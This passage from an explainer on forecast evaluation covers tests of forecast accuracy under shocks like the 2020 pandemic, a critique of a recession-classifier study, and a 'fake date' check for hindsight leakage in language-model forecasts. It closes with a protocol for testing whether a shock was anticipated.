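The survey's relative advantage grew in 2020, when its typical error fell from 22 to 16 percent of the naive one. But the statistic dropped below the critical value of 2.03 in size, so someone who looked only at the test would conclude that professional forecasters might be no better than assuming zero growth. (Their success in 2020 was early recognition, since respondents answer around the middle of the quarter and by May they knew about the lockdowns.)

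A changing average loss difference also makes the test unreliable when there are no extreme months. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that if the expected loss difference varies over time, the test almost never rejects a true hypothesis of equal accuracy in large samples, when it should do so 5 percent of the time. An insignificant result from an unstable period is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good.

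### Tests for breakdown and changing performance

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed tests for forecasts in unstable conditions. One of them concerns a single model. Giacomini and Rossi (2009), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define a breakdown as out-of-sample performance significantly worse than the model's performance on the data used to estimate it. The inputs are the loss $L_t$ of each out-of-sample forecast and the average loss $\bar L_t^{\,in}$ in the estimation sample behind it. The difference is the surprise loss, and the statistic is its average divided by its standard error:

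$$SL_t=L_t-\bar L_t^{\,in},\qquad t_{SL}=\frac{\sqrt n\;\overline{SL}}{\hat\sigma}.$$

A value above 1.64 indicates a breakdown at the 5 percent level. The test is one-sided because forecasters need not worry about unexpectedly small errors.

This test works well for recurring or lasting breaks. In the working-paper version, Rossi and Giacomini (2006) found a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation based on the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. They linked it to the volatility of inflation and to changes in how the Fed responded to the economy. A forecaster can also use variables like these to model surprise losses and estimate when the next breakdown is likely.

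A two-month shock is harder to detect. If model A's in-sample squared error is 1, its surprise loss is zero in the ordinary months and 99 in the two pandemic months. The statistic is about 1.4, so the test doesn't detect errors ten times the usual size. The pandemic can also hide later breakdowns. Re-estimating the model on all 60 months raises its in-sample loss to 4.3. If the squared error then doubles from its normal level of 1 to 2, the surprise loss is −2.3, which wrongly suggests that the forecasts have improved.

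Missing a breakdown in forecast accuracy can be damaging for a central bank. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that standard tests give too much weight to avoiding false alarms and so have little power in small samples. Their procedure sets the significance level to account for the damage a missed break would do.

For comparing two models, Giacomini and Rossi proposed the fluctuation test. It takes the same loss differences as the Diebold–Mariano test but averages them over a moving window of $k$ periods:

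$$F_s=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt k}\sum_{t=s-k/2}^{s+k/2-1}d_t.$$

The forecaster plots $F_s$ against time and compares its largest absolute value with a critical value that accounts for testing many windows. The critical value is about 3.0 when the window covers 30 percent of the sample. A was significantly better around dates when $F_s$ is below −3.0, and B was significantly better around dates when it is above 3.0.

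The one-time reversal test is designed to detect a single, lasting change in which of two models forecasts better. It suits a location shift, after which a model that adapts quickly may overtake one that doesn't. It is less suited to an outlier, which produces two reversals within months.

Rossi (2022) explains that it is better to test a model's forecasting performance directly than to look for breaks in its coefficients. A model may still forecast as well as before after its coefficients shift, and larger shocks may worsen its forecasts even if the coefficients are stable.

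The fluctuation test needs a window that covers a sizeable part of the sample, so it has the same weakness as the Diebold–Mariano test when a shock is very short. In the survey example, including the pandemic quarters reduces the largest absolute value of the test statistic from 5.8 to 2.5. Iacone and colleagues therefore recommend two methods designed for short episodes.

The S test applies when the dates of the shock are known. It measures how far the loss difference in the shock period is from its average and compares that distance with the distances in other periods. The result is significant if the distance in the shock period is larger than 95 percent of the others.

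The MAX procedure, which does not require exact dates, splits the sample into a training period and a later monitoring period. It signals instability if the largest squared loss difference occurs in the monitoring period. With 80 training quarters and three monitoring quarters, this would happen by chance about $3/83$, or 3.6 percent, of the time.

Iacone and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 80 periods each. The measurement noise in one forecaster's data had four times its normal variance in all, some or one of the periods. The table shows how often each method detected a difference.

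| Periods with noisier data | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 100% | 99% | 5% | 6% |
| The last 20 | 55% | 88% | 15% | 15% |
| The last one | 5% | 3% | 43% | 34% |

Each method gives a false alarm about 5 percent of the time, so the figures near 5 percent mean that the method cannot detect the difference. The right test therefore depends on how long the difference lasted. Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving the short unstable period out of the main comparison instead of pooling the sample. The S test can then show that 2020 was unusual, but one such event is not enough to show which model would forecast better in another.

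### A classifier tested on 2020–2024

A few recession months can determine a recession classifier's whole score. *Machine Learning and Deep Sequence Models for US Recession Prediction* (Yazdani, 2026) compares nine models that use 14 monthly predictors. In a test period from January 2007 to December 2024, three tree-based models reach an area under the ROC curve of at least 99.5 percent. Yazdani also splits the data into four eras and finds that accuracy fell after 2019, especially for simple models. The last three columns below are calculated from the reported figures.

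| Model | Area, 2008–2019 | Area, 2020–2024 | Pairs in the right order, of 116 | Recession months caught, of 2 | False alarms, of 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 99.4% | 73.3% | 85 | 1 | 23 |
| Elastic net | 99.5% | 69.0% | 80 | 1 | 22 |
| Random forest | 100% | 87.9% | 102 | 1 | 11 |
| Neural network | 99.6% | 91.4% | 106 | 2 | 13 |
| XGBoost | 100% | 95.7% | 111 | 2 | 16 |
| LightGBM | 100% | 96.6% | 112 | 2 | 14 |

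The period from 2020 to 2024 had two recession months and 58 expansion months, which gives only 116 pairs of one recession month and one expansion month. The area under the curve is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly. XGBoost and LightGBM, two similar tree methods, differ by one pair.

The probit's 73.3 percent has a standard error of about 21 points under a standard formula, even if March and April 2020 are treated as independent cases, so the 26-point fall from the earlier era is not statistically significant. The true uncertainty is larger because the two months belong to the same event.

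Most of the test period also overlaps with the training period. The paper states that Yazdani trained the models on data up to March 2020, which covers the first 159 of the 216 test months. The training set kept every recession month and a random selection of expansion months, so it included all but one of the 20 recession months in the test, the exception being April 2020.

This casts doubt on the claim that the tree methods were more robust to the pandemic. The predictors for March 2020 date from February, before the collapse. If the probit ranked April above nearly every expansion month, it ranked March above only about half of them, and so gave no warning of a recession that month. XGBoost and LightGBM flagged March, but their training data included that month, labelled "recession". Flexible models can memorise single cases much more easily than a probit can, so they may have flagged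 March because they had memorised it.

Nobody could have run this forecast at the time either, because the recession label for March 2020 did not exist until June and the predictors come from today's revised data. Yazdani leaves real-time data to future work. Chung's real-time test avoids both problems.

The pandemic has little effect on an overall score. A transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, missed both months of the Covid recession but still had the best Brier score in the full test, 0.015, and Yazdani praises its calibration.

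The false alarms are the study's most reliable result, because no model was trained on the 56 expansion months after April 2020. Every model in the table gave at least 11 false alarms between 2020 and 2024, and the two linear models gave the most. Yazdani attributes them mainly to the inverted yield curve and high inflation of 2022–24. This fits the yield curve's long false alarm, but it cannot explain all of them. The random forest's probabilities stayed between 35 and 50 percent in those years, so its false alarms must have come mostly in 2020 and 2021. The results for April 2020 also suggest that a model could use the March data to recognise a recession that had already begun.

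### Hindsight in language models

Language models make the overlap between training and test data harder to avoid. Any model trained on text from after 2020 has almost certainly been trained on accounts of the pandemic, the lockdowns and the recovery. If a researcher prompts it to forecast 2020 as though it were January of that year, a correct answer is no evidence that it could have made the forecast without those accounts. Researchers often instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date, but the instruction may not work.

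*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) describes a way to check whether a language model's forecasts draw on information it was told not to use. Eliseev and Seleznev gave a model the current interest rate, output growth and inflation and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They instructed it to use no other knowledge from the three years before the forecast date or from any later time. They then repeated the request with the same numbers but gave the date as 15 February 2030. If the model followed the instruction, its forecasts should be much the same both times. If they differ, the real date has probably led the model to use the excluded information.

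They tested three open-weight models, Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, on 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. The models forecast the Fed's interest rate, inflation and output growth, 100 times for each real date and 100 times for the fake one. That makes 144,000 forecasts in all. For each date, they measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions,

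$$D=\max_x\left|F_{\text{real}}(x)-F_{\text{fake}}(x)\right|,$$

and shuffled the forecasts between the two groups 10,000 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large.

None of the models passed the test for any of the three variables. After a correction for testing 80 dates at once, the highest of the nine p-values was 0.008. With a million shuffles instead of 10,000, it fell below 0.0001.

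The gaps were especially large around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for May 2021, all three models forecast higher output growth under the real date than when the same figures were dated 2030, because they associated the real date with the recovery from Covid. Given the figures for November 2008, they classified the period as a recession and forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates.

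A second version of the test used the forecast date itself as the cut-off, and again no model passed. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead as of August 2008, Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. The models' explanations rarely revealed hindsight this openly, so reading them is not enough to rule it out.

A model might respond to the year 2030 for reasons other than hindsight, so Eliseev and Seleznev also compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035. They found some sensitivity to the date, including a seasonal pattern in Qwen3's output forecasts, but most of the gaps were much smaller than those between real and fake dates. The results cover only one strict prompt and three models from 2025 that answer without extended reasoning. Passing the test would not have proved that a model was free of hindsight, since the same leaked information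 could affect both the real-date and fake-date forecasts.

A cleaner solution is to use a model whose training text ends before the shock. Eliseev and Seleznev cite He and colleagues (2025), who built a series of language models, each with knowledge that ends in a particular year. Because training is expensive, these models are far smaller than current ones, and a poor forecast may reflect their size. Still, a version that stops in 2019 would allow a fair test for 2020. The other clean method is to score only forecasts for dates after a model's release, but that leaves few outcomes to score.

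### A protocol for testing whether a shock was anticipated

1. **State the claim in advance.** Say whether the forecast concerns the date of the recession, its likelihood or its early recognition. Fix the horizon, the threshold and the result that would count as a failure. "A recession at some time in the next two years" and "a recession in March 2020" need separate tests.

2. **Rebuild the information set for each forecast day.** Use real-time data with their actual publication dates, including daily prices and weekly claims on the days they appeared. Use only the recession dates that NBER had announced. For a forecast made in January 2020, the training labels must contain nothing about that March.

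3. **Freeze the method before the shock.** Choose predictors, tuning and thresholds with data that end in, say, December 2018, and report every version tried. If a model signals recession in 10 percent of months, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting any given month by luck. With ten unrelated versions, the chance that at least one hits is 65 percent.

4. **Publish the probability for every month.** Start decades before the shock and continue well after it, so that readers can count false alarms. Show a cumulative error plot and give the scores with and without the shock.

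5. **Compare the model with a constant risk.** Suppose that the benchmark is a 15 percent probability of recession every month and that the model gave 30 percent for March 2020. On the log score the model gains $\ln(0.30/0.15)=0.69$ for that month. Each month without a recession in which it also said 30 percent costs it $\ln(0.85/0.70)=0.19$, so four such months more than cancel the gain.

6. **Check what moved the forecast.** Remove the predictors one at a time and see when the signal disappears. A signal from the summer of 2019 cannot have come from the virus. A signal from late January 2020 could reflect the outbreak, and the test should show which series carried it.

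7. **Keep hindsight out of language models.** Use a model whose training data end before the shock. If none is available, treat the result as a demonstration and report a fake date test with it.

8. **Count the shock as one event.** March and April 2020 are two months of data but a single success or failure. Repeat the test on other outside shocks, such as Japan's earthquake of 2011, without adjusting the method in between. A claim of skill at anticipating such shocks needs several successes and a record of the false alarms that came with them.
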